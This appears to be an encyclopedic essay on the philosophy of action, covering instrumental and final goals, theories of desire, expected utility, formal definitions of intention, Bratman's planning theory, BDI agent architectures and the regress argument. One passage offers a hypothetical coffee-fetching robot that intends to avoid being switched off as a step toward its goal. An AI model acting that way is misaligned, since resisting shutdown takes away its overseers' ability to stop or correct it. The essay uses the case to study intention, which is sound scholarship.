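# Whether an agent has any non-derivative goals: how intentions and purposes depend on beliefs and a goal system

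## What it means for a goal to be derived

One of the oldest distinctions in the philosophy of action is between what an agent (a person, an animal, possibly a machine) wants because it leads to something else and what the agent wants for its own sake. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle counted wealth and flutes among the things people choose for the sake of something else. Philosophers disagree about whether wants of the second kind depend on anything further. Perhaps people simply have them. Perhaps they rest on beliefs about what is good, or natural selection put them there, and perhaps a machine's goals all belong to whoever built it. People use the word "derived" for all these dependencies, but they are different relations, and a goal can be derived in one sense without being derived in the others.

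### A chain of goals

Ines saves part of her wages every month to pay for a flight to Lisbon, where she wants to see an old friend. Her beliefs are what she takes to be true, such as that the flight costs more than she has and that her friend still lives there. Her goals are states of affairs that she is disposed to bring about by whatever actions she believes will achieve them. A belief succeeds when it matches the world, while a desire succeeds when the world comes to match it. Philosophers since Elizabeth Anscombe have called this a difference in "direction of fit", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) explains.

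Ines's goal is, strictly, that she sees her friend, not the friend. Tucker, in *From an Axiological Standpoint*, argues that someone can aim to listen to Lucy or to learn from her but cannot have Lucy as a goal, because a goal is something one can make true. Stating a goal this way specifies when the agent has got what she wanted. A woman who wants tea normally wants to drink a cup soon, so owning a cup that she never drinks would not satisfy her.

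An instrumental goal is one that an agent holds because she believes that reaching it helps her to reach another goal. Ines's goal of saving money is a clear example. A final goal is one that she holds for its own sake, and seeing the friend looks like one. Final goals are also called intrinsic, ultimate or terminal goals. A goal can be both final and instrumental. A father can want his child to do well for the child's sake and also because he would otherwise lose sleep. Taking the flight might also be both, if Ines likes flying.

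Some goals depend on others without being means to them. Suppose Ines wants to be a tolerant neighbour and therefore wants to keep herself from shouting at a drunk under her window. Keeping quiet is itself tolerant behaviour, not something that causes tolerance later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire calls a desire like this a "realizer" desire. Like an instrumental desire, it depends on another goal and a belief, but the belief is that one thing would count as the other, rather than cause it.

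An agent's goal system consists of her goals, their weights, and the relations of support among them. In a rational agent, the strength of an instrumental goal depends on how strongly she wants the end and how useful she thinks the means is. If Ines's friend moves from Lisbon to Toronto, Ines loses interest in Lisbon but keeps saving, since she now needs the money for a ticket to Toronto. If the two of them fall out for good, she stops saving too, unless she also wants the money for something else, such as a bicycle.

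The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three uses of "intention": an intention for the future (Ines intends to fly in May), the intention with which someone acts (she saves with the intention of flying) and acting intentionally (she doesn't save by accident). In the first use, an intention is a commitment to an action or outcome, which is more than a strong wish. Ines wanted to visit for years before she decided to. In the second, it is the outcome she acts to bring about. She may seek one outcome in order to reach another, and this series may stop at something she does for its own sake, though whether it has to stop there is a separate question.

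### Four senses of "derived"

The goal of saving is derived in the most familiar sense, because another goal and a belief support it. We can call this instrumental derivation, a term that here also covers realizers. It concerns what sustains a goal now, and one can test for it, at least in imagination, by removing the belief and seeing whether the goal disappears too.

People can welcome one thing because of another without having it as a derived goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the example of a medical test whose results are good because they indicate good health, though they do nothing to produce it. A patient hopes for a clean result, but hardly any patient has it as a goal. A patient who did would be just as happy to get it by swapping her sample with a healthy person's.

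A goal can also be derived evaluatively, from a belief that its object is good. A parent may want to go to a school meeting because they judge it good to go, without any further aim that the meeting serves. Evaluative derivation is easy to confuse with derivative value, which Tucker defines as value that a thing has because something else has value. The encyclopedia's entry on value traces how such explanations run: helping people is good because it meets their needs, meeting their needs is good because it pleases them, and it just is good that people are pleased. These explanations connect one good thing with another, whereas evaluative derivation connects a person's goal with that person's own opinion. Ines may think friendship is good in itself, and her wish to see her friend may still depend on her thinking so. A smoker who craves a cigarette but thinks cigarettes are worthless has a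 goal that doesn't depend on a belief that its object is good.

Wanting a thing for its own sake can also be confused with thinking that its worth lies wholly inside it. In *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, Korsgaard (2012) distinguishes ends from means, and separately distinguishes intrinsic goodness from extrinsic goodness, which a thing has because of its relations to other things. She suggests that a gorgeously enamelled frying pan may be good as an end because of its role in people's lives. Shelly Kagan later added the example of the pen with which Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. If they are right, someone can want to preserve the pen for its own sake even if she would not care about an identical pen without that history.

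Historical derivation concerns where a goal came from. A goal is original if evolution, a designer or a training process gave it to the agent at the start. Otherwise, the agent acquired it later. Suppose someone listens to a record in the evening, not to relax or impress anyone, and would find it odd to be asked what the music is for. Her taste still has causes. *Twin modelling reveals partly distinct genetic pathways to music enjoyment*, an analysis of a large sample of Swedish twins, estimates the heritability of different facets of musical enjoyment at between 42% and 52%, and finds that most of the genetic influence is independent of how well people perceive music and how sensitive they are to rewards in general.

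Heritability measures how much of the variation in a trait is associated with genetic differences between people, so it doesn't show that natural selection favoured a taste for music. But suppose selection did favour it, because singing together bound groups more tightly. The listener's goal would then be derived historically, since that effect explains why humans have the taste, but not instrumentally, since she doesn't play the record to bind a group. She would keep playing it even if a biologist persuaded her that the theory was false.

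We cannot infer what an animal wants just from what its behaviour achieves for its lineage. When a mother bear risks her life for her cubs, biologists can call the behaviour altruistic, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on altruism notes that this broad use of the word does not imply that she acts "for the sake" of her young.

A goal's history need not be evolutionary. The entry on desire mentions a man who wants the Columbus Blue Jackets, an ice hockey team, to win for its own sake, and nobody is born wanting that. Every goal has some causal history, so if "derived" meant only "caused", every goal would be derived and little would follow. A substantive historical claim has to add that the source determines what the goal is really a goal for, or that it makes the goal not the agent's own.

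Finally, a maker or user can assign a purpose to an object. A corkscrew is for opening bottles because people make and use it for that. Korsgaard (1986) observes in *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value* that being an instrument can be essential to what an artefact is. Still, the corkscrew has no goals. It has no beliefs, so it is not disposed to do whatever it believes will open the bottle, and its owner can start using it as a paperweight without changing anything about it.

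Assigned purposes are harder to handle when the thing that has one is also an agent. A farmer may keep a dog to deter burglars. The dog may want to drive strangers off or may just bark out of fear, but the farmer's purpose for it is the same. A night watchman hired for the same job understands the purpose and adopts it as an instrumental goal, to earn wages. Another watchman might come to care about the farm. In each case the farmer assigns the purpose, but whether the agent has a matching goal, and whether that goal is final, depends on the agent.

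### Three senses of "absolute"

People who doubt that every goal is derived sometimes call a few goals absolute. They may mean that the agent holds the goal unconditionally, that nothing could make her revise it, or that it binds every agent whether or not they care about it. None of these follows from a goal being non-derivative.

Korsgaard's reading of Aristotle, whether or not it is what he meant, shows that an agent can hold a goal for its own sake but only under a condition. Aristotle sorts what people pursue into things they choose only for the sake of something else, things they choose both for themselves and for something else, and things they always choose for themselves and never for anything further. He ranks the last group highest. On the obvious interpretation this is strange, because it makes an end better for being useless. Korsgaard proposes that the middle group contains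 conditional ends, which people value for their own sake given that they are human beings leading human lives. People pursue amusement for itself, for example, but on Aristotle's account it deserves a place in life because nobody can work without rest. An unconditional end, which for Aristotle is contemplation, would make a human life worth choosing in the first place.

Tucker argues that if a friendship between two people is good only when it makes them happy, the value belongs to the wider state of their happy friendship, which is good without conditions. Treating goals the same way, by moving the condition into the goal, can change the behaviour they produce. Suppose someone wants a beer later if he isn't too tired. If his goal were instead to drink a beer while not tired, he ought to be disposed to take a nap so as to bring the whole state about. With the conditional goal, he may have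 no such disposition and just go to bed if he is tired.

Whether a goal is beyond revision depends on what could happen to it over time. Someone can hold a goal without any conditions on Monday and give it up on Friday after a conversation, while a craving that comes only late at night can outlast every effort to get rid of it. Philosophers in the pragmatist tradition of John Dewey deny that there is any timeless list of ends, because what is an end in one situation is a means in another. Their argument is against permanent ends, and it is compatible with people having ends for a while.

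To say that a goal binds every agent is to say that every agent ought to pursue it. G. E. Moore thought that some things are good independently of anybody's desires, and on such a view a goal might bind everyone even if nobody has it. Conversely, if all humans wanted pleasure for its own sake, that would not show that an agent built differently was mistaken in not wanting it. Kant's phrase "absolute value" can mislead here. He applies it to rational beings, whose worth he puts above all price, and the entry on value argues that this is best understood as a claim about how to behave towards such beings. A rule about how to treat people limits how agents may pursue their goals, and need not give them another goal.

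### What a desire is, and which goals count as final

A goal is the object of a desire, so which goals we attribute to an agent depends on our theory of desire. The theories agree that Ines wants to take the trip, since she saves for it, enjoys the thought of it and considers it a good idea. They disagree about agents who show only some of these signs, such as a man who still trains every morning although he no longer enjoys it and thinks it pointless.

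The most widely held theory identifies desire with a disposition to act, and the definition of a goal given above follows it. The clause about belief excludes tics: a woman who stutters is disposed to stutter, but she is not disposed to do whatever she believes would make her stutter. The clause does not exclude every unwanted act. Dennis Stampe's tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will produce a double fault, and nerves dispose him to serve that way even though he doesn't want to double-fault. The theory also appears to exclude some real desires, since people seem able to want never to have been born, which no action could achieve. This is less of a problem for a theory of goals, because a wish that nobody can act on is hardly a goal. On this theory, the man who trains every morning does want to train, and his goal is final if he would still be disposed to train after he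 stopped believing that training leads to anything else he wants.

On the pleasure theory he doesn't want to train at all. To desire something, on this theory, is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be so and displeasure when it seems not to be. Galen Strawson defends the theory partly by imagining creatures that can feel but can't act, and that would still seem to want the things that pleased them. The theory differs from psychological hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only thing anyone wants for its own sake. A hedonist would treat Ines's visit as a means to feeling good, whereas on the pleasure theory her wanting the visit consists in her delight at the prospect, and the visit can be a final goal. Critics reply that pleasure is an effect of satisfying a desire, so it can't be the desire itself.

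Other philosophers hold that to desire something is to believe that it is good, or for it to appear good. If they are right, having any goal consists in evaluating something as good, so evaluative derivation is not just one of several ways to acquire a goal. A final goal is then whatever seems good to the agent in itself.

Timothy Schroeder proposes that an organism desires something when it uses representations of that thing to drive reward-based learning, an unconscious process that in animals depends on the brain's dopamine system. Carolyn Morillo had identified the activity of the same system with pleasure, but there is evidence that rats without a working reward system still enjoy tastes. Schroeder's theory accounts well for a parent who is slow to help a child because they are sleepy, because the parent's disposition to act has weakened but their desire need not have. The theory also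 implies that a creature unable to move or feel could have final goals, as long as it could represent and learn in the right way, which many philosophers find hard to accept. Philosophers who take a holistic view count something as a desire when it shows enough of the usual signs, rather than requiring any single feature. How many signs are enough is often vague, so on their view there may be no sharp answer about the man who trains.

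Decision theorists use a number, called utility, for how much an agent wants an outcome for its own sake. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the agent believes each to be. If seeing the friend has a utility of 10 for Ines and missing her has 0, and Ines thinks the flight gives her a 90% chance of seeing her, flying has an expected utility of 9. Decision theorists don't give the ticket a utility of its own, because that would count the same want twice. Ines need not be able to feel these utilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a large enough set of consistent preferences between pairs of options fixes how strong each preference is. John Pollock objects that it would take at least a billion billion preferences to encode what three hundred basic desires could, and concludes that brains store desires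 instead.

A learning agent's reward is the numerical signal that adjusts its behaviour, and whether the agent also wants that signal is disputed. On Schroeder's theory, an animal whose learning is driven by representations of sunny days wants sunny days.

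## How beliefs and goals produce intentions

Goals lead to action only in combination with beliefs. Aristotle gives an early account of how the two combine, the practical syllogism, in *De Motu Animalium*, Chapter 7, where he asks why thinking sometimes makes an animal move and sometimes doesn't. When someone reasons about unchanging things, they put two premises together and see that something is true, but in practical reasoning they put the premises together and act. For example, a man needs a covering, and a coat is a covering, so he needs a coat. He ought to make what he needs, so he makes a coat. For Aristotle the conclusion is the making itself, provided nothing prevents it.

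In Aristotle's example, a man's goal of making a coat depends on his need for a covering. To find out where to begin, he reasons backwards from the coat to what it requires, perhaps cloth, and then to what the cloth requires, until he reaches something he can do now. Aristotle sorts the premises of this syllogism into those "of the good" and those "of the possible", which correspond roughly to a goal and a belief about how to reach it. An agent can act without spelling out every premise, as when a thirsty animal sees water and drinks at once. Nothing in the syllogism supports the man's need for a covering.

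### Reasons as pairs of desires and beliefs

Donald Davidson gave the idea its best-known modern form in a 1963 paper, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Whenever someone acts for a reason, he argues, she has a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind and believes that her action is of that kind. He calls this pair her "primary reason". The attitude can be a lifelong love of children, a sense of duty or a passing whim. It need not include a judgement that the action is worth doing. A man could want all his life to drink a can of paint without ever thinking it a good idea, even when he finally does it.

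The agent's beliefs also determine what she has a reason to do. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and alerts a prowler. These are four descriptions of one action. Wanting the light on gave him a reason to flip the switch but not to alert the prowler, because he didn't know the prowler was there.

Someone can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, without acting for that reason. Ines, who is saving for her flight to Lisbon, has a reason to walk to work because it saves the bus fare. One morning she walks, but only because the bus is full. Davidson explains the difference by arguing that a reason is the agent's reason for acting only if it causes the action. Many philosophers at the time, influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein, denied this and held that giving a reason redescribes an action so that it fits a familiar pattern, as when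 we learn that a driver who raised his arm was signalling. Davidson agrees that reasons redescribe actions. But the driver could know that he ought to signal and still raise his arm for some other purpose, so the pattern alone doesn't tell us why he raised his arm.

Philosophers disagree about what a reason is, but action depends on belief on either view. Hans-Johann Glock contrasts Davidson's view, that reasons are mental states, with the view that they are the things people believe or desire. If asked why she is saving, Ines would mention the price of the ticket, not her own state of mind. However, the price affects what she does only if she believes that is what the ticket costs. Davidson observes that when someone stamps on another person's toes in revenge, his belief that the other person had stepped on his toes explains the act whether or not the belief is true.

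For Davidson, if we know someone's primary reason for acting, we know an intention with which they acted, but we can know the intention without knowing the primary reason. James may go to church with the intention of pleasing his mother because he enjoys pleasing her or because he thinks it his duty. So we can know what someone is after without knowing whether the goal is derived from a belief about what is right. Davidson also thinks that people who say they did something "for no reason" usually mean they had no reason beyond wanting to do it. On his account this is still a primary reason, though it involves no further goal.

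### Expected utility

A person usually has several primary reasons that favour different actions. Decision theorists handle the conflict by comparing the actions' expected utilities. As a formula, the expected utility of an action A is

EU(A) = Σ P(O | A) × U(O)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes O, P(O | A) is how probable the agent believes O to be if she does A, and U(O) is the utility of O. An ideal agent picks the action with the highest total.

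The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, applies the formula to a man whose sister has pneumonia. Her survival has a utility of 1 and her death a utility of 0. She has a 90% chance of living with penicillin and a 30% chance without it, so the expected utility is 0.9 for giving her the drug and 0.3 for withholding it. If her brother came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia and that the two probabilities were reversed, the expected utilities would swap and he would withhold the drug, even though he wanted her to live just as much as before.

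Yudkowsky's main point is that outcomes have utilities and actions have expected utilities, and that these are different kinds of thing even though both are numbers. He uses the distinction against a philosopher who claims that a mother helps her son only to enjoy the belief that he is well. Somebody objects that a mother may die pushing her son out of the path of a truck, and so never enjoy that belief. The philosopher answers that she must have attached a feeling of importance to the decision. This answer is about how she ranked the action, but the original claim was that the outcomes she wants are all states of her own mind. On this model, people always choose the action they rank highest, whatever outcomes they want.

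An action's expected utility is always derived, because the agent calculates it from utilities and beliefs. People can still do things for their own sake. If Ines enjoys flying, a decision theorist can count "Ines has flown" as part of the outcome and give it a utility, but Ines still has to work out the expected utility of buying the ticket.

An outcome in this model includes everything that follows from the action. Yudkowsky imagines that saving the sister would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. Her brother would then let her die, because her recovery followed by the end of the world is a single outcome with a very low utility. He can still want her recovery for its own sake while wanting other things more, so his choice does not show that he wanted her to live only because of what came afterwards.

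The simple model has no instrumental goals, since actions lead straight to outcomes. They reappear once the agent represents how events cause one another. If some state reliably leads to what she wants however it comes about, she can save effort by aiming at that state and working out how to reach it. This shortcut is only as reliable as the causal connection. Someone who wants to drive to the shops needs to get into the car, but getting in by ripping off the door with a steam shovel would not serve that goal. Yudkowsky concludes that instrumental values depend strictly on beliefs once the utilities are fixed. Real people adjust more slowly when their beliefs change. Ines may hear on Monday that her friend will be away in May and still be comparing May fares on Tuesday.

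### What an agent intends

An ideal agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, but this does not determine which of the action's effects she was trying to bring about. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to identify those effects by defining the intention with which an agent acts, as opposed to an intention for the future. Roughly, an agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good for her had it been guaranteed to cause that outcome too. Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were sure to grow anyway, she would have no reason to water them, so she intends them to grow.

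The formal definition requires that

EU(π) ≤ EU(π̂, with Y fixed in W)

Here π is the policy the agent follows and π̂ is an alternative she could have followed. Y is a set of variables, such as whether an insurer pays, and W specifies the situations in which we fix each variable at the value it would have had under π. The inequality requires π̂ to be at least as good as π once these values are fixed. Y and W must also be minimal, meaning that the inequality fails if we leave anything out of them. The agent intends the outcomes that belong to such a minimal set.

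In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose we add numbers to the example: the payout is worth 100 to Bob, the fire costs him 20, and he doesn't care what happens to the car. The table gives his expected utilities if he thinks the insurer is 80% likely to pay and if he thinks it is 10% likely to.

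| | Payout 80% likely | Payout 10% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Burn the garage | 60 | −10 |
| Leave it alone | 0 | 0 |
| Leave it alone, but with the payout guaranteed | 80 | 10 |
| Leave it alone, but with the car's destruction guaranteed | 0 | 0 |

In the 80% case, burning the garage is worth 0.8 × 100 − 20 = 60. Leaving it alone with the payout guaranteed is worth 80, not 100, because the definition fixes the payout at what it would have been after a fire, and the insurer would have refused in a fifth of the possible situations. Since 60 ≤ 80, the inequality holds. Without the guarantee, leaving the garage alone is worth 0 and the inequality fails, so Bob intends the payout.

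Guaranteeing the car's destruction doesn't make leaving the garage alone any more attractive. Guaranteeing both the payout and the car's destruction satisfies the inequality, but so does guaranteeing the payout alone, so the pair isn't minimal. So Bob foresaw that the car would burn but did not intend it. This notion of intention matches what lawyers call direct intent. Under the broader notion of indirect intent, an agent also intends the nearly certain side effects of what she directly intends, so Bob would intend the car's destruction.

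Suppose instead that Bob has a grudge against Alice and that destroying her car is worth 10 to him. Burning the garage is now worth 70. If he were guaranteed the payout either way, leaving the garage standing would still be at least as good, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car, although he is glad about it. If destroying the car is worth 30, burning the garage is worth 90, and leaving it standing would be at least as good only if both the payout and the car's destruction were guaranteed. He therefore intends both, because even with the payout guaranteed, he would accept the loss of 20 from the fire to destroy the car.

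The minimal set can also contain several outcomes when none is sufficient alone. Ward and colleagues describe a woman who gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her tax, and who wouldn't give for any one of these benefits alone. If each benefit is worth 40 to her and the donation costs 60, giving has a net value of 60. Keeping the money would be worth 40 if one benefit were guaranteed anyway, which is less than giving, and 80 if any two were, which is more. Each benefit belongs to some minimal pair, so she intends all three. The charity also signs her up for its newsletter, which she doesn't intend.

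If Bob believes that the payout is only 10% likely, burning the garage is worth −10. Leaving it alone is already better without guaranteeing any outcome, so the smallest set that satisfies the inequality is empty, and no outcome counts as intended. If Bob chooses by expected utility, he won't start the fire. The change in belief removes the intention, even though he wants the money as much as before.

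Low probability alone doesn't rule out an intention. With a payout of 1,000 and the same 10% chance, burning the garage would be worth 80, and Bob would intend the payout again. Neil Sinhababu's *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (2013) gives the example of a basketball player who shoots from behind the halfway line just before time runs out. She knows such shots rarely go in, but her teammates would still be upset to hear that she hadn't intended to score.

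Intentions also depend on what the agent believes. In a case that philosophers have discussed since the 1960s, Louis sets out by car to kill his uncle. On the way he gets so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis doesn't know that the two are the same man. As he understands the situation, the pedestrian's death does nothing to bring about his uncle's, so he has no reason to want it. Ward and colleagues conclude that Louis did not intend to kill the pedestrian, or to kill his uncle by running him over, although he was on his way to kill his uncle by other means. An observer whose causal diagram showed one man instead of two would wrongly conclude that he did.

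The same case is awkward for the view that an action is intentional whenever a suitable desire and belief cause it. Louis's wish to kill his uncle helped cause the death by making Louis nervous, but he did not kill him intentionally. In 1963 Davidson hoped that someone would eventually state sufficient conditions for intentional action in causal terms, but he later gave up that hope and concluded that nobody could define the freedom to act without the notion of intention.

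An agent must also believe she can influence an outcome in order to intend it. Ward and colleagues imagine an algorithm that recommends videos and gains utility whenever its user keeps watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which counts as watching. An earlier definition, by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, implies that the algorithm could intend this because it is the best outcome available. The algorithm does not intend it under the newer definition, because the user would have fallen asleep whatever the algorithm recommended.

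The definition covers means as well as ends. If a robot must acquire beans, operate an espresso machine and avoid being switched off to fetch coffee, it intends each step, because it could skip any step that was sure to happen anyway. For the same reason, the definition doesn't separate final goals from instrumental ones. If Bob wants the insurance money to pay a debt, he intends both the payout and the repayment of the debt, because guaranteeing either one would make the fire pointless. Applying the definition requires already knowing Bob's utilities, though Ward and colleagues also offer a version for observers who can see only how an agent's behaviour changes.

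### Why beliefs and desires may not settle what to do

Suppose a morning flight and an evening flight to Lisbon suit Ines equally well and cost the same. The flights have the same expected utility, which is higher than that of staying at home. We can say that she intends to see her friend, because if the meeting were guaranteed either way, staying at home would be just as good. But if we compare the morning flight only with the evening flight, the two are already equally good without any guarantee, so no outcome explains why she took one rather than the other.

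Philosophers call such cases Buridan's ass, after a donkey that starves between two equal bundles of hay. Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford University, used one against Davidson. In his example, someone finds two bookshops equally attractive but can stop at only one. If intending to do something were just judging it at least as desirable as the alternatives, he would intend to stop at both, although he knows that he can't. Davidson had already found a related problem himself. In 1963 he thought he could explain intending to do something later in terms of acting with an intention. He eventually found that intending to do something later was the harder notion to explain, and that the others depend on it.

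Bratman answers that an intention is a commitment, and that people need commitments because they are planners. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, he stresses that people have limited resources for thinking and need to coordinate. Ines could toss a coin to choose between the flights, but that would only help if she then treated the matter as settled. Her friend has to know when to come to the airport, and Ines can't keep comparing the two flights every evening until May.

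Sinhababu reports that Bratman identifies three central facts about intentions. They control conduct, whereas an ordinary desire is only one influence on it. They have inertia, so an agent who forms one tends to keep it. They also serve as inputs to further practical reasoning. Once Ines intends to take the morning flight to see her friend, she has to work out how to get to the airport by six, and she turns down a late shift the night before. These new goals depend on her commitment to the morning flight as well as on her wish to see her friend. With the same beliefs and desires, she could have committed to the evening flight and would then have had different goals.

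In *Intentions*, a chapter on designing systems with several artificial agents, Singh sets out Bratman's requirements for a rational planner. The planner's intentions should be consistent with one another and with her beliefs. If she intends an end and believes that something is a necessary means to it, she should intend the means as well. She need not intend every effect she expects. Bratman's example is a bomber who intends to destroy a munitions plant and believes that the explosion will also destroy the school next door, but doesn't intend to destroy the school. The verdict is the same as in the case of Alice's car, but Bratman bases it on different grounds. He looks at what the bomber goes on to plan, and intending the side effect would only distract the bomber from his aim.

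People also do things intentionally without having intended them beforehand. Someone who intends to load a photocopier deliberately picks up a particular ream of paper, but she may have had no prior intention to use that one. Small choices between equal options are often like this, and they need no plan because nothing later depends on them. Bratman's argument is strongest when other decisions do depend on the choice.

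Agents should sometimes drop their intentions. If Ines learns that the airline has cancelled the morning flight, she ought to drop her intention to take it. Bratman thinks that people mostly keep their intentions out of habit, without deliberating about whether to reconsider, and he defends a limited way of judging such habits by their consequences. Singh doubts that any purely qualitative rule can determine how long an agent should persist, because that depends on the advantages and disadvantages of the actions and on the effort of thinking about them.

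The consistency requirements are also disputable. An author can believe every sentence in her book and also believe that at least one is false, since all long books contain mistakes. In *A preface paradox for intention*, Goldstein (2016) argues that intentions raise a similar puzzle, and concludes that a rational agent can violate both the rule against contradictory intentions and the rule that someone who intends each of two things should intend them together. If he is right, consistency is a less strict requirement for a long list of plans than for a choice between two flights.

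Sinhababu defends the older view that intentions are made of beliefs and desires. On his account, someone has an intention if she desires an outcome, believes that behaving in a certain way in a certain situation would make it more likely, and is disposed to start behaving that way, without further reasoning, when she believes she is in that situation. The force of this motive is the strength of the desire multiplied by how much the behaviour raises the probability of satisfying it, as in decision theory. Desires also direct attention and drive reasoning, and he uses these effects to explain features of intention that others think require a separate mental state. He presents this as a theory of human minds, and allows that artificial agents could have intentions of Bratman's kind that are not made of beliefs and desires.

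Equal options don't refute this view. Ines's desire to see her friend supports both flights equally, and a glance at the timetable might be enough to leave her disposed to take the morning one. But then neither the strength of her desire nor the content of her earlier beliefs determines which flight she takes, and this was the substance of Bratman's objection. The remaining dispute is whether the state she ends up in is a further kind of attitude or a new arrangement of a desire and a belief. Van Hees and Roy (2007) ask a related question, whether decision theory has room for agents who commit themselves by forming intentions or only for agents who choose the best means to the ends they prefer.

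The commitment is still not a final goal, because Ines would drop it if her friend moved away. Her goals and beliefs explain why she has a plan, but they don't determine which of the two plans she has.

### Belief-desire-intention architectures

Computer scientists have built Bratman's distinction between desires and intentions into artificial agents. In a belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture, the agent stores the two separately. A warehouse robot might have beliefs about where the shelves are and how much charge is left in its battery, and desires to deliver parcels, to recharge and to keep the aisles clear. It can't pursue all of these desires at once, so it deliberates and adopts some of them as intentions. It then looks for ways to carry them out, ignores options that would conflict with them, and doesn't reconsider all its desires every time something changes. It drops the intention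 to deliver a parcel if it comes to believe that it has delivered the parcel or that it can't.

*The Geometry of Desire* (Antunes, Nunes and Coelho, 2014) describes intentions in this framework as a specially constrained subset of desires. The desires can conflict and may even be irrational, but the rules of rationality apply to the intentions the agent derives from them.

Designers have to decide which consequences of an intended outcome an agent also intends. In Singh's formal model, an agent's strategy picks out the possible futures it prefers, and the agent intends whatever comes about in all of them. It may begin only actions that could help to carry out the strategy. The agent therefore intends every logical consequence of what it intends. If having an operation entails spending a day in hospital, a patient who intends to have the operation also intends to spend the day there, which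 is not how people normally speak. Singh accepts this for analysing artificial systems from outside, but calls it a shortcoming for anyone who wants to clarify the ordinary concept. Rao and Georgeff, who developed a logic for BDI agents, agree with Bratman that an agent needn't intend the side effects it expects, and call the difficulty of modelling this the side-effect problem.

Ward and colleagues define intention in terms of a causal model and utilities. They point out that BDI frameworks usually take intention as a primitive notion and don't combine easily with statistical learning, which makes them hard to apply to systems that acquired their behaviour in training.

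BDI also suggests that every intention comes from a desire, which Castelfranchi (2022), in *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, considers too narrow. He treats intentions as a kind of goal and desires as only one source of goals. Agents also adopt goals from other people, through norms, duties and instructions. A soldier may carry out an order that serves none of their own desires. Davidson would count the soldier's sense of duty as a favourable attitude towards obeying, so he and Castelfranchi disagree partly about the word "desire". But Castelfranchi's distinction makes it clear that the goal came from another agent, which the broader use of "desire" hides.

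### Where the starting goals come from

Each of these accounts requires a goal, or a number that represents one. The coat maker needs a covering, and the man at the switch wants the light on. For Yudkowsky's calculation, someone must first assign the sister's life a utility of 1. Antunes and colleagues say that in most BDI systems, desires are part of the data for the problem. They think no principle of rationality could supply these desires, and they describe desire as the agent's main connection to its creator.

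A goal that a modeller takes as given may not be final. In the example of the fire, Bob's utility depended directly on the payout, but only because the model left out why he wanted the money. A more detailed model could assign the utility to paying off the debt, and an even more detailed one could assign it to avoiding whatever he fears will happen if he doesn't pay. Decision theory permits all three, so the fact that a model must take some goal as given doesn't show that Bob wants anything for its own sake.

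Antunes and colleagues would rather have agents acquire their desires than receive them all at the start. They draw on René Girard, a literary theorist who held that people borrow their desires from those they admire or envy. Their proposed agents copy goals from their neighbours and then compete with those neighbours. The designer doesn't have to choose every goal such an agent will pursue, but must supply the rule it uses to decide whom to copy and when.

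## Whether every chain of means must end in a final goal

A model of Bob's decision to burn down his garage takes some goal as given, but philosophers use the regress argument to show that Bob himself must want something for its own sake. He may want to pay his debt to keep his house, and want the house for some further reason. If this series can't go on forever, it seems he must eventually reach a goal he wants for itself.

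### Aristotle's and Hume's versions

In the second chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle supposes that we desire some end for its own sake and everything else for the sake of that end. He also supposes that we don't choose everything for the sake of something else. If both are true, he concludes, this end is the best good. He defends the second supposition only in a parenthesis, where he says that otherwise the process would go on to infinity and our desire would be "empty and vain".

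Hume reaches a similar conclusion in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, the first appendix to his second *Enquiry*, by imagining a conversation. A man says he exercises to keep his health, and wants to be healthy because sickness is painful. If we then ask why he hates pain, he can't give a reason. He might also say that he needs his health for his work, that he works for money, and that money buys pleasure. Hume thinks it would be absurd to ask for a reason beyond that. He argues that one thing can't always be the reason for wanting another, so something must be desirable "on its own account".

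The man's silence is weak evidence by itself, since people also run out of answers when they have never thought about a question. Hume's argument depends on the general claim that a chain of reasons can't continue indefinitely, which he asserts without much defence.

If we keep asking what a goal is for, the answers can stop at something the person wants for itself, go on forever, or return to a goal already mentioned. Aristotle and Hume need to rule out the endless series and the loop to show that every chain ends in a final goal.

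Probably nobody has an endless series of goals, because people have limited minds. Aristotle's reason, that desire would then be empty, is more doubtful, since someone who wanted each thing for the sake of the next might still get every one of them. Coren (2018), in *Making Sense of the Sentence*, argues that the claim about empty desire appears false as it stands but is plausible as a claim about ordinary human lives and psychology.

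Neither passage mentions loops. Suppose Dan works only to pay for his car, and keeps the car only to get to work. He wants each thing for the sake of something else, yet he has just two goals. Vranas (2005), in *Aristotle on the Best Good*, points out that ruling out infinite chains therefore doesn't show that we want anything without wanting it for something else. Vranas thinks Aristotle made a mistake subtle enough that several commentators missed it.

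Other scholars have tried to defend the inference. Wedin suggests that a process that returns to its starting point counts as infinite in the sense of Aristotle's *Physics*. Vranas objects that something we want because of itself would then be a loop with one member, and so infinite, yet Aristotle certainly thinks that people choose honour and pleasure because of themselves. This objection depends on reading "for its own sake" to mean that a goal supports itself. The phrase could mean only that the person would want the thing even if no other goal supported it. Vranas himself recommends that anyone troubled by larger loops talk instead of ends pursued because of no end.

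Kraut appeals to Aristotle's principle that an end is more choiceworthy than the means to it. If Dan's car is for the sake of his job, the job must be more choiceworthy than the car, so the job can't also be for the sake of the car. Vranas replies that Aristotle may have meant only that the end is at least as choiceworthy as the means. A loop would then be possible as long as everything in it was equally choiceworthy.

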